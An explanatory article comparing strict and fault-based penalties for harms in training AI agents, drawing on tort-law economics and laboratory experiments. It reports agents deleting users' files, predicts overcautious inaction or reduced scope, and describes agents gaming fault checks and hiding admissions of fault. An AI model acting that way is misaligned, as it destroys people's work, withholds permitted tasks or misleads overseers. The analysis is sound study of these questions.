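# Penalizing All Harms or Only Negligent Harms When Training AI Agents

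## The two penalty rules and how they differ

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or driving a car. Developers train it partly by scoring what it does, and they can lower the score when it harms a bystander, meaning any person or system affected by its work other than its user or operator. They can penalize every harm to bystanders, or only harms that reasonable care would have prevented. The first rule resembles strict liability in law, and the second resembles negligence. Whether the choice of rule changes how the trained agent behaves is an open question.

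Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server that several firms share. In one run, the agent deletes a folder without checking who owns it and destroys another firm's files. In a second run, it checks the owner, the date of last use and the backups, and all three indicate that the data is abandoned. It deletes the folder, but the ownership record is wrong, and another firm again loses its files. A strict penalty lowers the score by the same amount in both runs, while a fault-based penalty lowers it only in the first, where the agent skipped the ownership check.

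According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, published in August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude freed 700 GB by deleting the developer Sebastien Guillemot's data folder, along with a week's work. Claude had earlier proposed extra logic to protect files still in use, but Guillemot had objected that the resulting code was far too complicated. The files belonged to Guillemot, so no bystander lost anything. If they had belonged to a bystander, a strict penalty would apply because of the loss alone, while a fault-based penalty would depend on whether the agent still had a duty to take a precaution that its user had dismissed.

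### How a penalty trains an agent

An agent's policy determines its next action from what it has observed so far. In current systems the policy is a large neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A penalty is an amount the scoring rule subtracts. To calculate it, the rule multiplies the harm by the penalty weight, which therefore sets how much task success one unit of harm cancels.

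In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1.0 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 each time it leaves the road. The run continues after a crash, so a car that hits another and then reaches its goal ends on 0.25, more than the zero it would get by staying parked. A car that crashes twice before reaching its goal ends on minus 0.5, less than it would get by staying parked. If the collision penalty were above 1, a single collision would make parking the better choice.

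That formula has no term for who was careless, so it is a strict penalty in form, which is common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several safety terms that punish collisions and give no credit for driving safely relative to the risk. Under such a rule, the weight matters a great deal, and no single value suits every stage of training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that a car that still drives badly can correctly learn from a heavy collision penalty that its driving is not safe enough, and get stuck in a habit of not moving. As one remedy, the paper considers starting with a small weight and raising it as the car improves.

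Training procedures don't account separately for bad luck. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) explains that many of them run a group of attempts at the same task and compare each score with the group's average. An attempt teaches the agent something only if its score differs from the others. Under the strict penalty, a careful clean-up that ends in a loss scores below the average, so the procedure makes everything the agent did in that run a little less likely, including the careful checks. Over enough attempts, the checks become more likely again, because runs with checks end in harm less often than runs without them. Even then, the strict penalty still discourages the agent from deleting anything at all. A fault-based penalty doesn't lower the score of a careful run that ends in harm through bad luck.

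### Three rules side by side

People often confuse a third rule, the conduct penalty, with these two. In Li and Shi's working example, a fixed program checks each action and the state of the system just before it, and subtracts a set amount for a forbidden act, such as a command that deletes a directory with everything in it. The penalty applies whether or not anyone loses anything. Li and Shi paired it with a reward for finishing the task, since an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. When they trained with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run.

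| Rule | What triggers the penalty | What the trainer must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict penalty | Any harm the agent causes to a bystander, however careful it was | Harm |
| Fault-based penalty | A harm to a bystander, if the agent took less care than a set standard required | Harm and care |
| Conduct penalty | A forbidden act, whether or not harm follows | The act alone |

A fault-based penalty differs most clearly from a conduct penalty in a run where the agent skips the ownership check and the folder really was abandoned. Nobody has lost anything, so neither the strict nor the fault-based penalty applies, but a conduct penalty for skipping checks does.

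Measuring harm is harder than it looks in the table, because the trainer has to decide what the agent caused by comparing events with what would otherwise have happened. A negligence rule requires the trainer to measure care as well. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, illustrates the work involved. It counts a car as at fault if it drives into a stopped vehicle or one ahead of it. In an ordinary collision, a car standing still at the moment of contact is never at fault. A car struck from the side or from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes, and it counts as changing lanes if it overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Contact with a vulnerable road user always counts as the car's fault, so the rule is effectively strict for those victims.

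These tests are precise, but they use positions and movements around the moment of contact as a rough stand-in for care. They would classify a car as blameless if it stopped for no reason in fast traffic and the next driver hit it. An agent trained on such a classification could learn to avoid blame by being stationary at the moment of contact.

Some reward functions use the word "blame" but don't measure how much care the agent took. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) bases the reward on whether the agent was a cause of a bad outcome, under a formal definition of causation. The agent reliably learned an otherwise less rewarding policy under which it was not to blame when a forest burned down. In the table's terms, this rule is closer to a strict penalty.

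### Strict liability and negligence in law

Both harm-based rules have precedents in tort law, the part of civil law under which people sue those who have injured them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) defines strict liability as a rule under which defendants may have to pay for harms they caused even if they took all due care to avoid them. The textbook cases are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. American courts are reluctant to extend the rule to other activities. They consider how large an activity's risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, whether the activity is valuable to society and how common it is. Makers of defective products often face a strict rule too, although *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that disputes over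 a product's design can come close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. A strict penalty in training reaches much further than strict liability does, because it covers everything an agent does, including routine actions such as opening a folder.

Negligence is the default rule. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, and a defendant pays only for harm caused by failing to take that care. The best-known formula for that standard comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944, two men from a tug rearranged the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The row broke loose, and one barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left 21 hours earlier. If he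 had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called for help from nearby tugs, which had the pumps to keep the barge afloat.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Hand named three quantities: the probability P that a barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

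B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula, and the ruling was narrow. He held that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour where barges were constantly being moved. He remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and did not decide whether an attendant was also required at night.

Invented figures show how the formula applies to the disk example. Suppose the ownership check costs $2 in time and computing, one clean-up in 500 destroys a stranger's files without it, and the average loss is $5,000. P × L is then $10, which is more than $2, so skipping the check is negligent. If the check still lets one bad deletion in 10,000 through, it prevents $9.50 of expected harm, and skipping it is still negligent. Asking a person to confirm every deletion, at $30 a time, could prevent at most the 50 cents of expected harm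 that remains after the check, so an agent that does not ask is not negligent.

Those 50 cents are the residual harm, the expected harm that remains after the agent has taken the required care. The agent is charged for residual harm under a strict penalty but not under a fault-based one. If the trainer measures everything correctly and sets the weight to match the true loss, this is the only difference between the two rules for an agent that meets the standard, and both give it the same reason to run the $2 check. Economists' distinction between care level and activity level helps explain whether the charge of 50 cents per job changes anything else. The care level is how much precaution an actor takes each time, and the activity level is how often or on how large a scale it acts.

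Trainers rarely have such exact numbers, and they cannot simply borrow the courts' standard of care. A jury can decide after the fact what a reasonably careful person would have done, but a scoring program needs the answer written down in advance. For AI agents, such standards are still only proposals. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers, which would require, among other things, points where the agent stops for confirmation and logs that let someone later trace where it drifted from its instructions. If a trainer sets the standard too low, the agent learns that some careless harm goes unpenalized, and if the standard is too high, the fault-based penalty starts to work like a strict one.

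### Penalizing an agent and holding a developer liable

Whether developers should be strictly liable in court is a different question from how they should score their agents. Liability moves money from companies to victims, while a training penalty is a number in a program that compensates nobody and that the developer can change overnight. The legal question is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October on a Senate bill that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and on a House draft that would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls for strict liability when the most powerful models cause catastrophes, while Ramakrishnan,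 in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule.

The two questions can have different answers within a single law. A bill before the Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers liable however careful they had been, but only if the AI system's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human. The bill therefore holds the developer strictly liable but judges the agent's behaviour by a fault-based standard. Similarly, a company under strict liability could train its agent with a fault-based penalty because it expected the agent to be more useful, and pay for the remaining harm itself.

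### What the rules might produce

Under either rule, the trainer wants the agent to take proper care, which means checking who owns the files, deleting what it should and finishing the job. Inaction means declining or stopping a task that was worth doing, as when the agent refuses to clear any space because some folder might belong to someone. Reduced scope is harder to notice. It means doing a smaller or safer piece of the job than the user asked for, as when the agent empties only its own temporary folder. Because a strict penalty applies to residual harm, the natural worry is that it pushes agents towards inaction and reduced scope.

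The matching worry about a fault-based penalty is excuse-seeking, in which the agent creates or argues for conditions under which a harm does not count against it. It might run an ownership check that can never fail, or get the user to approve a list too long to read. The closest behavior researchers have studied is "norm avoidance". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is in part about this behavior, proposes countermeasures that include recording whether the agent itself defeated a norm while running. A strict penalty makes excuses about care worthless, but an agent can still gain by making a harm look like somebody else's doing.

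A trainer who used an agent's admissions of fault to measure its care would teach the agent to stop making them. One agent made such an admission after it deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. It wrote that it had deleted them "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

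No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent twice, once under each rule, and compared the results, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Economists have worked out how rational actors should respond to strict liability and negligence, and other researchers have observed how people respond, but a neural network in training is neither a rational actor nor a person. The best policy under each rule can be derived mathematically from the reward function, though training may not find it. Experiments with simulated worlds, driving and language models do involve trained agents, but their penalties only partly match the ones in the table. Tests and incidents show how deployed agents behave, usually without showing which penalties shaped them.

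## What the economics of tort law predicts

Economists who study accidents work out what an actor would pay under each liability rule and derive the choice that costs the actor least. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, extended this analysis from how carefully people act to how often they act, and found that the two rules lead to different choices only in how often people act. These results are deduced for an actor who knows the risks, weighs only average gains and losses, and can pay for any harm. They cannot show that a driver, a company or a neural network behaves like that actor.

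### Why both rules lead to the same care

An actor spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The cost to society is the care plus the expected harm,

x + p(x)h,

and x* is the level of care that makes this sum smallest. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100:

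| Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is x* here because it costs 3 more than no care and reduces expected harm by 5. High care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2 more.

Under strict liability, the actor pays for its care and for every accident. Its expected cost is x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimize, so the actor chooses moderate care.

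Suppose that under a negligence rule, the court sets the standard of care at x*. An actor gains nothing by spending more than x*, since it already owes no damages at x*. If it spends less, it is liable, and its expected cost is x + p(x)h. That is at least x* + p(x*)h, and therefore more than the x* it would pay by complying. In the example, a compliant actor pays 3, while one that takes no care expects to pay 15. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) credits Brown (1973) with first showing that both rules lead to x*.

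### Why activity differs

Moderate care still leaves an expected harm of 10, which the actor pays for under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a driver for whom driving carefully costs $50 a trip in time and effort. Each trip still does $70 of expected harm to other people, so its full cost is $120. Under strict liability, the driver skips a trip that is worth $80 to them. Under negligence, the driver compares $80 with $50 and goes, which leaves society $40 worse off. The driver takes a trip worth $150 under either rule.

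In symbols, let b(z) be the benefit of carrying out an activity z times, so that b′(z) is the benefit of doing it once more. A strictly liable actor stops when

b′(z) = x* + p(x*)h,

which is also the best stopping point for society. Under negligence the actor carries on until b′(z) has fallen to x*. The larger the residual harm p(x*)h, the more excess activity there is. Where careful conduct leaves almost no risk, the rules hardly differ, and Shavell suspects that this is true of many everyday activities, such as mowing a lawn or playing catch.

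According to Shavell's 1980 paper, a court that can only use negligence can partly remedy the problem by demanding somewhat more care than x*. The extra care makes each trip safer but less attractive, so people make fewer trips.

### When victims can reduce the risk

In the driving example, only the driver could change the risk. Real pedestrians can also reduce it, by looking before they cross and by walking less. Under plain strict liability they have no financial reason to do either, because the driver compensates them in full. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the driver from liability if the victim was careless. Pedestrians then take proper care, but they still walk too much because the driver must still compensate careful victims.

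Under negligence, by contrast, careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents they cause, so they drive too much. Pedestrians bear their own losses, so they take the right amount of care and walk the right amount. Negligence is therefore the better rule when limiting victims' activity matters more than limiting injurers' activity.

Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on both sides' care can lead both sides to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity. For example, a driver and a pedestrian will each choose the right amount of driving or walking only if they bear the whole loss from an accident. They cannot both bear it, because compensation shifts the loss from one to the other.

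In practice, Shavell expects injurers' behaviour to matter more than victims'. Injurers usually have more ways to be careful, and people at risk of death or serious injury protect themselves regardless of the compensation they would receive. The second reason is weaker when only property is at stake. For instance, firms that share a server might stop backing up their files if they expected full compensation for any loss.

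Shavell's 2005 survey points out that strict liability doesn't weaken victims' reason to take precautions if injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses. Much like such a payment to the state, a training penalty compensates nobody, so a strict penalty gives bystanders no less reason to protect themselves than a fault-based one does. The main economic argument for negligence over strict liability therefore has little force for training an agent.

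### What a court has to know

Once a court has established who caused the harm, it needs to know only h to apply strict liability. To apply negligence, it must also know how much care the actor took and the optimal care x*, which it cannot find without knowing what each precaution costs and how much it reduces risk. Adding a contributory negligence defence to strict liability narrows this difference in the information required, because the court must then determine how careful the victim should have been.

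The information problem also affects how much care people take. A court can often work out how fast a driver was going, but hardly ever how often the driver checked the mirrors. A negligence rule therefore gives drivers little reason to check their mirrors, while a strictly liable driver gains from checking whenever the harm prevented outweighs the effort. Similarly, Shavell argues that a strictly liable construction firm might replace an old crane, while a firm under negligence might keep it because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one.

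Courts leave activity levels out of the negligence standard because, to decide whether someone drove too much, a judge would have to know how many trips the driver took and what each was worth to the driver. Shavell concludes that actors will choose badly about activity only because the standard omits it. The same is true of anything else the standard omits, such as a firm's research into safer technology.

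The line between care and activity therefore depends on what a court can examine. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, merely driving on a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent, however careful the driver, unless the route is very useful. The court is then judging the decision to make the trip, so a driver who wants to avoid liability has to consider whether the trip is worthwhile. If a court could set the right standard for both care and activity, a negligence rule would lead to the right amount of each.

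A trainer is better placed than a court to limit the scale of an agent's actions, because it can record every command the agent runs and has already assigned a value to finishing the task. It could write such a limit into the standard of care, for example by counting it as careless to delete more folders than the job required. But the trainer would have to think of the limit in advance, and an agent penalized only for negligent harms has no reason to take precautions the trainer left out.

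### When damages do not match the harm

The case for strict liability assumes that damages equal the harm. If they are higher, Shavell expects too much care and, at least under strict liability, too little activity. We can calculate the size of these effects by adding the activity's benefits to the earlier example. In Shavell's figures, doing the activity once is worth 40 to the actor, a second time adds 20, a third 9 and a fourth 2. The following table shows the actor's best choice when the court sets damages at different multiples of the true harm. Society's net gain is the actor's benefit minus the cost of care and the true expected harm.

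| Damages as a multiple of the harm | Choice under strict liability | Society's net gain | Choice under negligence | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No care, 3 times | 24 | Moderate care, 3 times | 30 |
| 1 | Moderate care, 2 times | 34 | Moderate care, 3 times | 30 |
| 2 | High care, once | 26 | Moderate care, 3 times | 30 |
| 5 | Does not act | 0 | Moderate care, 3 times | 30 |

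With accurate damages, strict liability gives the best possible result. Doubling the damages makes the actor take more care than is worthwhile and act half as often. If damages exceed 4.25 times the harm, the actor stops acting altogether, because even with high care a single round would cost it more than the 40 it would gain.

Negligence gives the same result in every row. Actors who take the required care pay no damages, so the size of damages doesn't matter to them unless it falls below a fifth of the harm, at which point paying is cheaper than taking care. Strict liability does better than negligence only when damages are between 0.6 and 1.75 times the harm. The exact limits depend on Shavell's invented figures, but in general courts need to set damages accurately under strict liability and the standard of care accurately under negligence.

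Damages equal to the harm can also deter too little. If victims identify the injurer only half the time, the injurer expects to pay only half the harm, and a court would have to double the award to restore the incentive. An actor with few assets has little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. A trainer who capped the penalty would create the same problem, because an agent that had reached the cap would receive no further penalty for doing more damage.

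### When the standard is wrong or uncertain

An actor that knows the standard of care is too low takes only the care that the standard requires. If the standard is too high, the actor complies as long as complying is cheaper than being liable. In the first table, the actor would meet any standard that cost less than 13, even though spending more than 3 on care isn't worthwhile. If the standard cost more than 13, the actor would ignore it, take moderate care and pay for its accidents, as it would under strict liability.

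Uncertainty about how a court will judge an actor's care can lead the actor to take too much. In another of Shavell's examples, high care costs 5 and lowers the probability of an accident to 9%, so moderate care is still best for society. The court mistakes moderate care for no care 33% of the time and for high care equally often, but it mistakes high care for no care only 5% of the time. The actor's expected total cost is then about 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. The actor therefore chooses high care to avoid being wrongly found negligent, even though the court is as likely to overestimate moderate care as to underestimate it.

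Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty can also make actors less careful. Let r be how risky the actor's conduct is, L(r) the expected harm and F(r) the probability that a court finds the conduct careless. At the best level of risk, r*, the actor gains by taking slightly more risk if

[1 − F(r*)] L′(r*) > F′(r*) L(r*).

The left side is the part of the extra harm that the actor expects not to pay for. The right side is the increase in its chance of being held liable, multiplied by the full harm. If the right side is larger, the actor is too cautious. This tends to happen when the harm is large and a small change in conduct greatly changes the chance of liability.

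The excess caution comes from the jump in liability at the standard, where an actor that falls slightly short pays for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell considered charging such an actor only for the harm above what a compliant actor would have caused. This removes the excess caution but leaves actors with too little reason to be careful, because they may still escape liability. Multiplying the smaller charge by 1/F(r*) corrects this. If the court charges for the full harm instead, the best multiplier is always smaller than 1/F(r*), and it falls below one when actors would otherwise be too cautious.

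Their most complete remedy also pays actors who do better than the standard, in proportion to the harm they avoid. Uncertainty about the standard then no longer distorts how much care actors take. Courts could hardly use such a rule, since every actor would have to appear before a judge, including those who had harmed nobody. A trainer could apply it more easily because it already scores every run. But a credit on every job would offset much of the charge for residual harm, and so weaken the restraint on activity that distinguishes a strict penalty.

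### How negligence can reduce activity

Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, argue that a negligence rule can lead people to do too little, contrary to the usual view that it leads them to do too much. The rule requires only precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. An actor may therefore keep its activity small enough that an expensive precaution is never required.

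Suppose a company can clean up to twelve servers a day and earns $20 for each. Without a backup system, each job carries $10 of expected harm to other firms. The system removes this risk and costs $100 a day, however many jobs the company does. At twelve jobs the expected harm is $120, more than the system costs, so working without it is negligent. The company would make $140 with the system. If it does only ten jobs, the expected harm is $100, so it can legally do without the system and make $200. It therefore turns down two jobs, and other firms bear $100 of expected harm. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm, leaving an expected profit of $100, so it would buy the system and do all twelve jobs.

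Here negligence produces less care and less activity than strict liability. The reversal depends on the precaution having a fixed cost. In Shavell's model, the actor pays for care each time it acts, so doing less never makes a precaution unnecessary. But many precautions in computing, such as setting up backups or building a test environment, take a fixed amount of work. An agent penalized only for negligence might therefore do only part of a job, to stay below the size at which its standard of care would require such a precaution.

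How common this is remains unclear. Grady, in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, agrees that insufficient activity is central to negligence law but disagrees about how it arises. Gilo and Guttel propose a new form of liability. According to *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, a critical reply, it would cover failures to take precautions that were not worth their cost, whenever the threat of liability would stop actors from keeping their activity too low. *Liability for insufficient risks* (2008) also recommends regulations that set minimum levels of activity. In training, a reward for finishing the whole job could serve the same purpose if it outweighed what the agent gained by avoiding the precaution.

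### How courts choose between the rules

A chemical spill near Chicago led to one of the best-known American rulings on when to apply strict liability. A railway tank car filled with acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, leaked in the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad's freight yard. District Judge Moran put the spill at between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons and the evacuation at about 3,000 people. The railroad sued the shipper, American Cyanamid, under both negligence and strict liability. Its documents showed $981,022.75 in cleanup costs, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987).

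On appeal, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), the Seventh Circuit held that sending acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area does not make a shipper strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak and that proper care could prevent such leaks. On that view, negligence liability was enough because proper care would leave little harm for strict liability to control.

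This reasoning fits Shavell's model, in which strict liability is useful mainly where an activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care. But American courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability, and in the 2018 article Shavell calls this a mistake. A blasting firm decides whether to train its workers by comparing the cost of training with the damages it would avoid, and the number of other firms that use explosives doesn't affect that comparison. Exempting common activities also gives up the benefit of strict liability where accidents are most frequent. Shavell found no other country with this requirement. In France, for example, the leading case on strict liability concerned a delivery truck that struck a girl.

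Nearly everything an AI agent does is common, including deleting files and sending messages, so a trainer who copied American doctrine would use a fault-based penalty for almost every action. Under Shavell's argument, the trainer would instead consider how much harm each kind of action causes even when the agent is careful. That might be very little for reading a file but a great deal for changing the settings of a network that a hospital depends on.

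The economic account is not the only way to understand these rulings. *What is a Tort?*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that it has never had much influence in other common-law countries, where judges tend to connect tort law with the morality of how people treat one another. This affects how well economics explains what courts do, but not the deductions about how a rational actor would respond to a given rule.

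### Predictions for any penalized decision-maker

The deductions assume only that an actor tries to maximize its gains minus its penalties, so they apply to an AI agent to the extent that training makes it do this. If the trainer measures harm correctly and sets the right penalty weight, a strict penalty should make the agent turn down only jobs worth less than their full cost, including harm to others. In the disk clean-ups described earlier, an ownership check cost $2 and left 50 cents of residual harm. The agent would accept any clean-up worth more than $2 under a fault-based penalty, and any worth more than $2.50 under a strict one. Clean-ups worth between $2 and $2.50 are not worth doing once the residual harm is counted, so turning them down does not count as inaction.

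The theory predicts inaction when the penalty weight is too high. At a hundred times the true harm, the remaining 50 cents of harm counts as $50, so the agent does better by asking a person to confirm every deletion, at $30 each. Even if confirmation prevented all the remaining harm, the agent would turn down every clean-up worth less than $32. A fault-based penalty with the same weight would not change the behavior of an agent that was sure it met the standard. An agent that was unsure what the standard required might take needless precautions under that penalty too.

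A fault-based penalty would likely fail in other ways. The agent would likely neglect any precaution that the standard omits, and it may make a job smaller to avoid a precaution that only larger jobs require. If it can influence how the trainer judges its care, seeking excuses should also reduce its penalties.

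## How people behave under the two rules

Few experiments have tested whether people respond to liability rules as economists predict. Guerra and Parisi say this is partly because it is hard to observe how careful people are in everyday life. In a laboratory, experimenters can pay volunteers according to either rule and record every precaution. The volunteers are mostly students playing for small sums, so the results indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

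### Care in the laboratory

In one of the earliest tests, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), subjects chose how much to spend on preventing accidents in each of 35 periods. In theory, both rules should have led to the same spending. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports that the subjects under negligence met the standard throughout, as long as it was not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, subjects spent too much in the early periods and too little by the end.

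The drift may come from how people learn from experience. Someone who meets a negligence standard pays the same amount every period, whether or not an accident happens. Under strict liability, care saves money only by preventing accidents, so after a lucky run it can look like wasted money. An AI agent in training also learns from a limited number of attempts whose outcomes depend partly on luck, so it could drift in the same way.

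Accidents in that experiment harmed nobody, but in one by Angelova and colleagues, an accident wiped out another participant's money. They recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, of whom 180 went on to the main experiment. Each started with 40 tokens and, in each of ten periods, faced a 5% chance of causing an accident, which they could reduce to 1% by paying one token. People who cared only about their own money would never pay without liability and would always pay under either liability rule. Subjects paid 50% of the time with no liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant.

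The two rules therefore performed about equally, as the theory predicted, but liability changed behaviour less than predicted. Without liability, subjects who considered themselves less selfish often took care anyway, while those who considered themselves more selfish took less. With liability, care no longer varied with how selfish subjects considered themselves.

Many subjects may have still skipped the precaution under liability because the stakes were small. When the victim had 30 tokens, spending one token on care saved a strictly liable subject 1.2 tokens on average. The net gain was 0.2 tokens, or about 3 euro cents at roughly 17 cents per token. An agent would also learn little from a penalty weight that made care only slightly more rewarding than carelessness.

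### Turning down harmful acts that are worth doing

Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, tested whether liability also discourages worthwhile acts. Their 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, played 20 rounds in changing groups of four. In each round, everyone chose between a harmless action that earned 6 tokens and a harmful one that took 4 tokens from each of the other three players. The harmful action earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 tokens, and only the person choosing knew how many. After subtracting the 12 tokens of harm, the harmful action left the group better off than the harmless one only when it earned 20 or 22.

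Under strict liability, participants who chose the harmful action paid 12 tokens in compensation. Under negligence, they paid only if the action had earned 14 or 16 tokens. Some groups played under full enforcement, while in others participants who owed compensation had to pay it only half the time. The table shows how often participants chose the harmful action.

| Earnings from the harmful action | Strict liability, full enforcement | Negligence, full enforcement | Strict liability, half enforcement | Negligence, half enforcement |
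|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (not worth doing) | 9.5% | 15.0% | 41.8% | 54.3% |
| 16 (not worth doing) | 18.3% | 15.0% | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| 20 (worth doing) | 83.2% | 94.0% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 22 (worth doing) | 91.3% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

With no liability, participants chose the harmful action 88.2% of the time when it earned 14 and 96.9% when it earned 16. Both rules greatly reduced those rates. But strict liability also discouraged harmful actions that were worth doing. With full enforcement and earnings of 20, participants declined to act 16.8% of the time under strict liability and 6.0% under negligence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a strict penalty causes inaction, and it found a modest effect.

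The size of the gain may explain part of the effect. An action that earns 20 leaves a strictly liable person with 8 after compensation, only 2 more than the harmless option. Under negligence, the same action pays 14 more than the harmless option. Someone who is confused or slightly reluctant to hurt others is more likely to pass up a gain of 2 than a gain of 14.

With half enforcement, the average gain under strict liability rose to 8, yet participants still declined 16.3% of the time. Concern for others may explain this, because half the harm went uncompensated. In a simple model fitted to the choices, participants weighted a token of other people's uncompensated loss at 28% of a token of their own without liability, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. When Deffains and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, the gap between the two liability rules was no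 longer significant.

The harm in this game was certain, so participants never had to learn how risky an action was. A careful AI agent, by contrast, would usually cause harm only occasionally.

### When victims can retaliate

Mittlaender, in *Retaliation, Remedies, and Torts*, found that injurers took more care under negligence than under strict liability. The experiment, run in Prague, paired 168 participants as injurers and victims. An accident happened half the time, and the victim lost 80 points if the injurer had spent nothing on care. Spending 10, 20, 30 or 40 points on care reduced the loss to 48, 24, 8 or 0. Mittlaender set the negligence standard at 20 points because that minimizes the total of spending on care and average harm.

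Victims could also spend points on punishment, and each point took four from the injurer. When the same pairs played 19 rounds, injurers spent an average of 19.9 points on care under strict liability and 25.4 under negligence. Injurers who met the negligence standard owed nothing to victims who were harmed anyway, and victims often retaliated. Average punishment was more than twice as high under negligence as under strict liability. In a one-round version, injurers again spent more on care under negligence, but the difference was not significant.

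Victims can't take revenge on an AI agent in training, so the agent need not develop this kind of overcaution. It still could if a trainer based its score partly on complaints from bystanders, since people who lose their files may complain even when the agent was careful.

### Punishing accidents as a lesson

People often punish accidents even when they can see what the other person was trying to do. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) used dice to separate intentions from results. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gave that player all the money on a roll of 1 to 4, an even split on 5 and nothing on 6. Another die usually gave an even split, and the third usually gave the other player everything. For every combination of die and result, the other player decided in advance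 how much to add to or subtract from the roller's payout, up to $9.

The study included 180 people, with 30 pairs in each of three versions of the game. In the version with a choice of dice, 11 of the 30 responders based their decisions on the result alone, 14 on both the result and the die, and none on the die alone. The other five responded the same way every time. On average, a selfish result cost the roller $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one.

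People responded to results partly because they wanted to even out the money. Even when rollers had no choice of die, a selfish result cost them $2.17. Partial control over the result added an estimated $2.12 to the punishment.

Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents can teach people to avoid them, if they have some influence over the outcome. Suppose a fairer die produces a selfish split one time in six. If the roller loses $4.29 for each selfish split, the selfish die costs $2.86 a turn on average and the fairer die costs 72 cents. A roller who learns from these losses has a reason to switch dice, even if nobody explains the punishment. Punishing results also protects against people who lie about their intentions. A strict penalty trains an agent to take care in the same way, and the trainer doesn't have to judge the agent's explanations.

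But the responders could see which die the roller had chosen. By punishing only that choice, they could have taught the same lesson without punishing a roller who chose fairly but was unlucky. The players were also anonymous and met only once, so there was no later round to apply the lesson in. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people carry over a habit formed in repeated dealings. Their experiment measured how people punish but did not test whether the punishment improves later behaviour.

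For an AI trainer, the argument for penalizing all harms is strongest when care is hard to measure. Harmful results may be the only evidence of what to change if nobody knows which precautions work. But when a log already records whether the agent checked who owned a folder, penalizing a deletion that caused harm despite a proper check adds little information.

*To Punish or to Leave*, a follow-up to the dice game, predicted that people deciding whether to keep a partner, rather than whether to punish one, would consider only intentions, because these are a better guide to future behaviour than an accidental result. By the same reasoning, a developer deciding whether to release an agent should examine how carefully it acted in tests, even if its training penalized every harm.

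### Defensive medicine

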